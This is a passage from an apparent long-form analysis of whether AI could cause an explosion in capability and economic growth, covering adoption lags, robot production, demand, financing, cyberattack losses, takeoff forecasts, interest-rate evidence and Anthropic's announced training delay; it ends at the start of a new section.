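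The argument from slow adoption is weakest against an explosion in AI capability. AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals or retailers to adopt a new model, because they can use it in their own research before releasing it. The measured speed-ups at Anthropic and OpenAI happened while most firms saw no effect. An AI company may still take months to learn to use a new tool well, as the software company did, and slow adoption elsewhere could leave it short of revenue to pay for chips. But slow adoption by customers could not stop an explosion if software improvements alone were enough to cause one.

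### What a lag would do to a growth takeoff

Moll and Imas accept that capabilities are exploding but expect AI to affect economic growth with "long and variable lags". If firms all waited and then adopted AI together, a takeoff would come later but be just as fast. Gradual adoption spreads out the gain, so growth never becomes as rapid.

In the earlier example, machines make three-quarters of all tasks practically free and output rises about sevenfold. If such machines arrived in 2030 and adoption spread that gain evenly over five years, growth would average 48 per cent a year. Over 20 years, it would average only 10 per cent.

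The lag would do more damage if it applied again and again. Suppose a fully automated economy would grow by 30 per cent a year if firms could use new machines at once, but that every new set of machines takes *L* years to come into productive use. Growth then depends on how much the economy could invest *L* years ago, when it was smaller. If *g₀* is the growth rate without a lag and *g* the rate with one, both continuously compounded, then

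*g = g₀ × e^(−gL)*

| Lag | One-off gain complete in | Average growth until then | Growth if every round of investment waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2035 | 48% | 14% |
| 10 years | 2040 | 22% | 10% |
| 20 years | 2050 | 10% | 7% |

If each new set of machines sits unused for five years, the economy doubles during that time, and growth falls to about half its original rate. But lags of 10 or 20 years are unlikely to recur, because a firm that has already rebuilt its work around AI can use the next model without rebuilding everything again, just as an electrified factory could install a better motor.

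A one-off reorganisation of office work in rich countries could plausibly take five to ten years, given how fast firms are adopting AI and how quickly one software company changed its review process. Medicine, transport and public services could take much longer, and would hold back the parts of the economy that depend on them. In this example, a ten-year lag would still allow growth above 20 per cent a year during the 2030s. Slow adoption alone would rule out explosive growth only if the lag were closer to 20 years, or if AI able to do most of the work arrived much later than 2030.

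## How fast machines, factories and spending can grow

A firm that is ready to automate its work still has to acquire the machines. Copying software costs almost nothing, but a robot takes metal, motors and electricity, and a firm has to expect a return before investing in one. Explosive economic growth therefore requires physical production to multiply, with enough buyers and investors to support it. An explosion in AI capability requires far less, mainly chips and the power to run them.

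### Machines that build machines

If machines can build more machines without human help, their number can grow like a population. The speed of growth depends on the payback time, or how long a set of machines takes to produce as much value as it cost. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that could pay for itself in six weeks by working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour.

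But a robot also needs a factory, tools and a power supply before it can make another robot. Suppose each robot works with $270,000 worth of other equipment, and the whole set produces $200,000 worth of new machines a year after paying for materials and repairs. The payback time is then 1.5 years. With no delay in putting new machines to work, the stock grows according to this formula, in which 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2:

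*doubling time = 0.69 × payback time ÷ share of output reinvested*

Construction delays slow this growth in the same way as a recurring adoption lag.

| Share of output reinvested | No delay | Six months to build each new set |
|---|---|---|
| All | doubles in 1.0 years (95% a year) | 1.3 years (67%) |
| Half | 2.1 years (40%) | 2.4 years (33%) |
| A fifth | 5.2 years (14%) | 5.5 years (13%) |

In this example, growth reaches 30 per cent a year only if the owners reinvest about 40 per cent of what the machines produce, or 45 per cent with the delay. The price of the robots matters less. Free robots would cut the payback time only from 18 months to 16, and if robots cost $300,000 each, the stock would still double every two years if the owners reinvested everything.

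### Estimates of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call this process an industrial explosion. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they expect it to begin with AI directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories using current technology could copy themselves about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. That estimate relies on past falls in production costs and comparisons with living things. Bacteria show that copying this fast is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build a microscopic machine that does it and also does useful industrial work.

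Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, makes the most detailed case for a doubling time of about a year. The calculation starts from US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces the workers in each industry with robots and computing power, adds the equipment each industry needs, and finds the mix of industries that grows fastest when it reinvests all its output. With no new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers, output doubles roughly every year.

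Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that, after allowing for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays, output would double every 1.2 years if factories ran almost around the clock. If people also consumed a plausible share of the output, the doubling time would rise to 2.2 years, or growth of nearly 40 per cent a year.

These rates are far higher than the 3 per cent growth that Jones and Tonetti's figures imply for a fully automated economy, mostly because of different assumptions about saving. The 3 per cent figure is based on people saving a fifth of their income. If they saved all of it, the same figures would imply growth of 35 per cent. Binder's rates are higher still, partly because an economy built for growth would build little housing and run its machines for longer. How fast machines multiply therefore depends partly on how much people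 choose to reinvest.

### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy mostly produces consumer goods and services, and little of the machinery and metal that rapid growth would require. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models a shift toward producing more of these, industry by industry. In its model, if half of output goes to investment and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. It grows by about 17 per cent a year during the first doubling and 35 per cent a year during the second.

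The energy industry grows slowly because it is already large and power stations are expensive. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. The 4.3-year figure is also optimistic in some ways. The model assumes complete automation from the start, factories running around the clock, and investment always going where it adds most to growth. Real investors would make mistakes, although high prices for scarce machinery would guide them toward better choices.

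Raw materials look like a weaker obstacle. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs has a small effect on growth. Copper is one of the harder cases. The copper content of average ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent now. Binder estimates that it would fall to about 0.15 per cent in an economy ten times as large, close to the point at which extraction would take at least a hundred times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment has to be somewhat larger. Oil would largely run out once the stock of machines and buildings had grown fourfold. An economy that switched to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

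Permits and construction could cause longer delays. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the owners in the earlier example reinvested half their output and had to wait three years for every new set of machines, growth would fall from 40 to 21 per cent a year. Binder replies that if one place refused permission, investors would build in another, and the country left behind would face pressure to change its rules. This is a good reason to doubt that regulation could prevent an industrial explosion everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect one soon, because governments can take years to respond.

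Chips may be a harder problem. A commenter on Part 1 argued that it might be impossible to double chip production every year, however much people spent, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, but acknowledged that the tables could hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The commenter's point applies to any input that money cannot quickly buy. A shortage of a machine that accounts for a thousandth of total costs can still stop production if nothing else does its job.

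### Robots in 2026

Industrial robots have long been strong and precise enough for factory work, but they lacked the intelligence to handle unfamiliar situations. That is changing. According to Binder, robots that learn from recordings of people operating machines by remote control can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. To replace a worker, a robot would also have to be very reliable. One that made an attempt every minute and succeeded 96 per cent of the time would still fail more than twice an hour, and someone would have to fix each mistake.

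General-purpose language models can increasingly direct robots too. People already use them to operate robot arms, pilot drones and write programs for robot dogs. This progress makes it look more likely that capable robots will arrive within a few years, but a robot that can fold laundry is still far from being able to do a person's whole job.

Simple robots are already cheap. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree charges about $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid, and that Tesla hopes to cut the price of its larger Optimus robot to $20,000. But production is tiny compared with the number of people who do physical work. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated 2025 output and its recent growth rate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

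| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The rapid growth in humanoid robots is a poor guide to future growth. Most buyers want them for research or marketing, and doubling is easier from a few thousand than from a million. The supply of parts would also limit an expansion. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement. The entire world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

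Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips, and factories can expand quickly when demand is strong enough. US production of fighter planes grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it. Denain and Rivière imagine a similar surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

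Suppose production reached 10 million robots a year, and each robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people. One year's robots would then do as much work as about 1 per cent of the world's workforce. If production doubled every year after that, the robots would match the whole workforce after about seven years, in the late 2030s. At that pace, a worldwide physical takeoff could not happen by 2030, but it could happen within 15 years if capable robots arrive soon. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the possibility of robots building other robots, which could shorten the later stages.

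### Who would buy the output

Extra workers would spend most of what they earned, but extra robots would add to demand only if their owners spent or invested the proceeds. Moll and Imas therefore say that double-digit growth requires, among other things, buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers what happens if automation leaves too few buyers. On an imaginary island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners, each of whom wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. If machines take over all the work, the workers have no income, and the owners together want just 200 items a day. Machines that could produce 10,000 stand mostly idle, and nobody has a reason to build more.

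Imas's numerical version shows how the division of income matters. Wages start at 60 per cent of total income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents, which averages out at 62 cents. People also spend a basic amount that does not depend on their income, set at 38. In this model, output equals total spending:

*output = basic spending ÷ (1 − average share of an extra dollar spent)*

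Output is therefore 38 ÷ 0.38, or 100. Automation then cuts the wage share to 5 per cent, so the average falls to 23.5 cents. Goods become 30 per cent cheaper, but people already have nearly all they want, so basic spending rises only to 40. Output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

Imas does not expect this to happen, because it depends on extreme assumptions. If cheaper goods slightly more than doubled basic spending, output would not fall even if wages disappeared. People have also kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Governments could spread the income from machines through a public investment fund, as Alaska does with some of its oil money. Imas concludes that weak demand is more likely to keep growth near the low end of forecasts than to shrink the economy.

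Wages can rise even if their share of output falls. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall under full automation, because workers would receive a much smaller share of a much larger output. If output rose tenfold while the wage share fell from 60 to 12 per cent, total wages would double.

The simple model also ignores investment. When Imas adds it, investment has to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than half to keep output at 100. Imas considers this unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear. But owners in the earlier example would also have to reinvest about half of output for explosive growth. The same saving could therefore cause a slump or fund explosive growth, depending on whether firms expect new machines to make a profit.

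Firms would have good reasons to expect a profit at first. Machines that paid for themselves in 18 months would be an exceptional investment. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so people would have uses for more than three further doublings of output. But firms build for customers who can pay, and many of the people who would use that output are poor.

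Another commenter on Part 1 asked who would be "buying a car every other day" if the economy kept doubling. One answer is that companies and governments may keep investing in machines long after consumers have enough, because they fear falling behind. If two equal countries could grow at Binder's fastest rates, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the industrial output after two years. This answer is plausible for military rivals, but the economy would then produce mainly weapons and factories, which might do little for living standards.

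Low wages could also leave too little saving to pay for new machines, a risk that Edhan and Hellman examine. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which the stock of machines eventually shrinks for this reason. Saving by the machines' owners could prevent this.

### What the data-centre boom has added

The AI building boom shows how a surge in investment affects an economy. Companies in the United States are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that the extra building had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. The stock market boom also encouraged people to spend, and the two booms together had raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent.

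The effect is small mainly because so much of the equipment is imported. Data-centre spending had risen by 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, and imports made up about three-quarters of the increase. The boom also came when the US economy had few spare workers, so higher interest rates held back other investment. Over the past year, construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 per cent, and factory construction, which would need to rise in an industrial explosion, fell by 22 per cent.

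But Furman's estimate is weak evidence against a future takeoff, because it covers spending on data centres and leaves out any productivity gains from the AI they run. Furman calls those gains "debatable and not large" so far. The imports also raised output in the countries that made the equipment, so the effect on the world economy was larger than on the United States.

The AI buildout is getting harder to finance. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that it will take an average of 3.6 per cent of US GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, a larger share than the railway or electrification booms took. Investment by five of the largest technology companies is likely to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their businesses generate. Companies are therefore relying more on leases, loans and outside investors. These sources can supply far more money than the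 companies' own cash, but they also make the buildout more vulnerable to a loss of confidence.

Rapid growth in one industry can also raise costs in others. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices have risen in industries that supply data centres, including memory chips. Phone and computer makers also need memory, so they have to compete with data centres for it and pay more.

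Data centres are therefore likely to grow partly by drawing resources away from other products. Binder expects the same at the start of an industrial explosion, when investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. High prices encourage suppliers to expand, so the shortages should ease. But in an economy on course to double every year or two, new shortages could appear before the old ones had been resolved.

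### Whether cheaper computing leads to more spending

Investors will keep paying for data centres only if revenue grows, and falling prices make that harder. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above one, total spending on computing rises as the price falls, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If it is below one, people use more computing but spend less on it.

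Small differences in the price elasticity of demand matter because prices are falling so fast. Suppose prices fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found for AI of a fixed ability, and nothing else changes. Spending then rises by about 67 per cent a year if the elasticity is 1.2, but falls by about 40 per cent a year if it is 0.8.

Artificial light shows how demand can fail to keep up with falling prices. Imas notes that the price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but nobody wanted 40,000 times as much of it, and lighting became a tiny part of the economy. Quiggin thinks the price elasticity of demand for computing has been close to one for decades, since information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. Quiggin now leans towards the view that AI will transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely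 unchanged, in which case most of the money spent on data centres would be lost.

But past demand may be a poor guide, because better AI can do new kinds of work. A lamp can only produce light, while AI that learned to run a warehouse would attract money that firms now spend on wages. Firms also need time to find uses for cheaper AI, so demand could respond more strongly over five years than over one. Quiggin's argument is therefore strongest for the next few years. If revenue falls short of expectations before AI can do much more of the world's work, investment in chips could collapse, which would delay explosive growth in both AI capability and the economy.

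### Losses from cyberattacks

Moll and Imas also list AI-driven cyberattacks among the things that could prevent double-digit growth. Such attacks would do more damage in an economy run by machines, because one flaw in widely used software could stop many factories at once. In October 2026 an attack on French supermarkets affected at least 150 Intermarché shops and almost 100 Coopérative U shops, according to AFP's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026). The chains had to turn off refrigerators, and prosecutors reported that the attack had caused fires. *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift towards similar physical disruption in the United States. Neither article attributes the attacks to AI, but AI could make attacks like these cheaper and more common.

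Attacks would have to be extremely destructive to prevent explosive growth directly. If the stock of machines would otherwise grow by 30 per cent a year, and attacks destroyed an extra 5 per cent of it each year, growth would still be about 25 per cent. Attackers would have to destroy a fifth of all machines every year to bring growth down to 10 per cent. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Caution may slow growth more than the damage itself, if firms keep people in charge of factories and power stations because they do not trust the software to withstand an attack.

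## Forecasts of when it could happen

The conditions for a takeoff could be met years apart, so a predicted date means little unless the event is specified. Some forecasters date the automation of AI research, others the arrival of AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and others explosive economic growth. As of late 2026, some forecasters expect automated AI research within about a year, while most economists expect growth to stay near its usual rate for decades. Both groups could be right, since they are forecasting different events.

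### Older predictions

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, as Li and colleagues recount. Instead, population growth began to slow within about a decade of the prediction, as families became smaller.

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left, and Kurzweil's date of 2045 is nearly two decades away. Both men were mainly predicting intelligence and technology, but Kurzweil also wrote that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation compared this with actual growth from 2002 to 2024, which averaged a little over 2 per cent. Computers improved greatly in those years, so Kurzweil's mistake was expecting better technology to produce faster growth.

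### Automated AI research and superhuman AI

In a small pilot study in 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely AI progress was to triple in speed by 2029. The experts gave it a 20 per cent chance and the superforecasters 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60 per cent that AI research would no longer need people by the end of 2028. Clark had evidence that outsiders lacked, but people who build AI may also be inclined to believe in its importance.

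The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes the most detailed forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent, during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening, were somewhat later because it could happen decades after 2027 but not decades before. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

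The group's forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. In April Kokotajlo moved his median earlier, to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

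The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such a system a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

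Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If about 80 per cent of the extra speed comes from AI, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
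|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that AI company staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

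The methods behind these dates share much of their evidence, so their agreement adds less support than agreement between independent methods would. Most depend on METR's report or on what Anthropic's staff say about their own work. METR also would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

In the group's own model, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. Suppose the prior chance was 4 per cent, and METR was ten times as likely to report such a finding if the speed-up was real as if it was not. The chance that it was real would then rise to only about 29 per cent. The forecasters had good reason to go higher, since they had never fully trusted the model. But people should also check such a surprising measurement, and data from a second company would help a great deal.

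Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This requires AI to go from superhuman research to superhuman performance in law, management and all other white-collar fields within months. If Reed is right that most skills require practice in the world, this step could take much longer, even if the forecast date for superhuman AI research is correct. The forecast also concerns when AI could do the work, and firms might take years to use it.

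### Explosive growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, including estimates by Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Martin Baily and colleagues. All are below 3 percentage points except those from Epoch AI's GATE model and a scenario by Korinek and Suh.

| Forecaster | Method | Added growth per year |
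|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Share of tasks worth automating, times savings per task | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Similar, with savings that rise over time | 0.15 points |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Tasks exposed to AI in over 900 occupations | 1.5 points |
| Baily and colleagues, 2023 | More productive office workers and faster innovation | 2.8 points |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Full automation within 20 years | 18 points |
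| GATE, 2025 | Investment in computing power leads to automation | 30 points |

Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20 per cent of tasks, that firms would profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, and that AI would cut labour costs on the automated tasks by 27 per cent. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so under these assumptions productivity would rise by about 0.7 per cent over the decade. The 23 per cent comes from Svanberg and colleagues' estimates for computer vision, which are now out of date. The Penn Wharton and International Monetary Fund estimates use the same number, so they do little to confirm Acemoglu's result.

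But replacing the 23 per cent with 100 per cent would raise the gain to only about 3 per cent over the decade, or 0.3 points a year. The forecast is low mainly because it assumes that AI will remain useful for a fifth of tasks and will save about a quarter of the labour cost of each. It is a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 could add, but a poor guide if AI keeps improving.

GATE has the opposite weakness because it calculates what an ideal planner would do. That planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly 30 times what the five largest technology investors will probably spend in 2026. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect US growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

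Most people who follow the subject expect something close to normal growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports that economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 per cent chance. Even in that case, the experts expected annual growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Their disagreement with people in the AI industry is therefore largely about economics. Moll and Imas report, for example, that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

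*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Anthropic's research institute, works out what different assumptions about AI would imply for 2030. In its modest scenario, US GDP is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI, compared with 8.3 per cent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one. Growth reaches 15 per cent a year only in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that about 10 per cent of the 10,980 US adults surveyed had expectations in line with the extreme scenario.

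The scenarios leave out advanced robots and most of the feedback from AI into research, so growth could be faster than in the extreme case. They also leave out weak demand and financial crises, which could make growth slower. Some economists who reviewed a draft saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others argued that the model could underestimate how much AI speeds up technology.

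*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a wager made in August. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a recession does not count.

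At these odds, MacAskill's side should expect to profit if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent. However, money may matter less to people in an economy growing that fast. If a dollar would then be worth half as much to them, MacAskill's side would need a chance above 33 per cent to make the bet worthwhile. Even if Moll wins, explosive growth could still come later in the 2030s. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a longer wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if world output or energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30 per cent in any year before 2043.

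### Combining conditions into a date

Suppose a growth explosion by some date requires five conditions, each with a 70 per cent chance of holding by then. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. If they are so closely linked that either all five hold or none do, the chance is 70 per cent.

The truth probably lies in between. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI becomes capable enough to help with every condition. Each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding if AI becomes that capable, and a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is 36 per cent, about twice what it would be if the conditions were independent.

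Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce too low an estimate, because forecasters rarely give any step a probability close to one. Someone who splits an argument into ten steps and gives each a cautious 90 per cent ends up at about 35 per cent, even if several of the steps were nearly certain. A list of steps can also overlook other routes to the same result. It might require established firms to reorganise, for example, when new firms could replace them instead. The same problems affect the case for slow growth, which also depends on several claims.

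When a growth explosion could begin depends on the last of its required conditions to be met. Suppose AI automates research in 2028, offices finish reorganising in 2035, and there are enough robots by 2038. An explosion that needs all three cannot begin before 2038. Automating research a year earlier would not change that date unless it also meant having enough robots sooner.

The date by which all the conditions are likely to hold is also later than the typical date for each one. If five independent conditions each have an even chance of holding by 2035, the chance that all of them do is 3 per cent. For that chance to be even, each condition would need an 87 per cent chance of holding. This helps explain how someone can expect automated AI research in 2027 and still doubt that growth will explode by 2033.

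### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth. If computers and software can easily replace other inputs, their falling prices should raise capital's share of income, increase information technology's share of the capital stock, and speed up productivity growth. Nordhaus found that most of these signs were missing and the rest were developing slowly, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

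The signs in 2026 are mixed. Spending on data centres has risen to about 2.5 per cent of US GDP, as a singularity would require. But Furman finds no large productivity gains so far, and Jones and Tonetti found that the share of business income going to computers had fallen since 2000.

These tests may give little warning. If AI adds 0.05 per cent to output this year and its contribution triples every year, it will add 0.15 per cent next year and 0.45 per cent the year after. Gains this small are hard to tell apart from ordinary fluctuations, but two years later AI would be adding 4 per cent. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, almost all the divergence comes after 2027, so today's economic data cannot be used to tell which one is under way. The tests can also give false alarms, since a speculative bubble in data centres would raise investment in information technology just as a real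 takeoff would.

### What interest rates imply

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates would rise if investors expected a takeoff. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Borrowers would therefore have to offer more to attract savings. In the standard model of saving,

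*r = ρ + γg*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* (rho) is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1 and people are certain that growth will rise from 2 to 30 per cent, the interest rate rises by 28 percentage points.

Nobody is certain, however, and a modest chance of a takeoff has a much smaller effect. A payment of $1,000 in 30 years is worth little to someone who will by then be hundreds of times richer, or dead. With *γ* at 1, if investors see a probability *p* of either outcome well before a bond matures in *T* years, its yearly yield rises by about

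*−ln(1 − p) ÷ T*

For a 30-year bond, a 20 per cent chance adds only about 0.7 percentage points, and an even chance adds 2.3.

In early 2026, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds yielded about 2.5 per cent, up from slightly below zero at the end of 2021. Most of the rise came in 2022, when central banks were fighting inflation and few investors were thinking about AI. These yields are good evidence that markets did not consider an explosion nearly certain, but they are compatible with a 10 or 20 per cent chance of one, because heavy government borrowing or a change in inflation policy can easily move yields as much as a chance of that size would.

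The direction of the effect is also open to dispute. Workers who expect AI to destroy their wages may save more, which would push interest rates down. In a 2025 study, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Investors may also be wrong. Someone who was sure of a takeoff could profit by betting on higher rates, but might have to wait years for others to agree. Few people have enough money to move the government bond market alone.

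### How late an acceleration becomes visible

Direct measurements of AI progress should give earlier warning than economic data, but even these have limits. In the model by Li and colleagues, the number of new ideas an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth is roughly

*n = (12z²)^(1/3) ÷ ℓ^(2/3)*

Here *ℓ* is how much each idea raises the logarithm of the pace at which new ideas arrive, and *z* is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of error. If each idea improves capability by 1 per cent and the exponent is 1.39, as in the earlier example, the observer needs about 129 ideas. By then, capability has grown 3.6-fold and ideas are arriving about 65 per cent faster than at the start.

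Weaker feedback takes longer to detect. With an exponent of 1.05, the observer needs about 500 ideas, which take nearly two and a half years to arrive, and by then capability has grown about 150-fold. Real observers have much less data. One estimate by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. Two figures this uncertain are not enough to tell whether the pace will keep rising or has made a single jump.

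Forecasts also don't become more precise relative to the time remaining as the singularity approaches. If progress comes in leaps that each double capability, the average wait for the singularity in the model with an exponent of 1.39 is 19 months, give or take about seven. When the average wait has fallen to 1.9 months, the uncertainty is still about three weeks, more than a third of the wait.

Li and colleagues also prove that the average wait can be infinite even if an explosion is certain. This happens when forecasters cannot rule out feedback barely above the threshold, because the waits in those cases are so long that they make the average infinite. The median wait stays finite, but it doesn't show how late the explosion could be.

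### Deliberate delay

Companies and governments could also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a very substantial delay in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January.

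The delay would do much less to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median postponement of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so a model trained in January should be better than one trained in November would have been.

Waiting periods between finishing a model and using it for AI research would have a larger effect, because they lengthen every round of improvement.

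| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The estimates assume that the waits continue throughout a takeoff. They come from the group's model, which did not predict METR's finding, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The conclusion that a repeated wait delays progress more than postponing a single training run is more reliable.

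Much longer delays would probably require an international agreement, since a company or country that stopped alone could lose its lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group's forecast of automated AI research in 2027 assumes that nobody adopts such a plan.

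## Arguments that sceptics of a near-term takeoff must answer

Most objections to a near-term takeoff each concern a single condition, such as the supply of chips or the speed of adoption. People who expect a takeoff also have broader arguments, which keep some force even if a sceptic is right about that condition. They point to the long history of accelerating growth, to the sceptics' record of underestimating AI, and to effects that could arrive without a jump in economic growth. The two sides also disagree about which of them has the burden of proof.

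### Growth has sped up before

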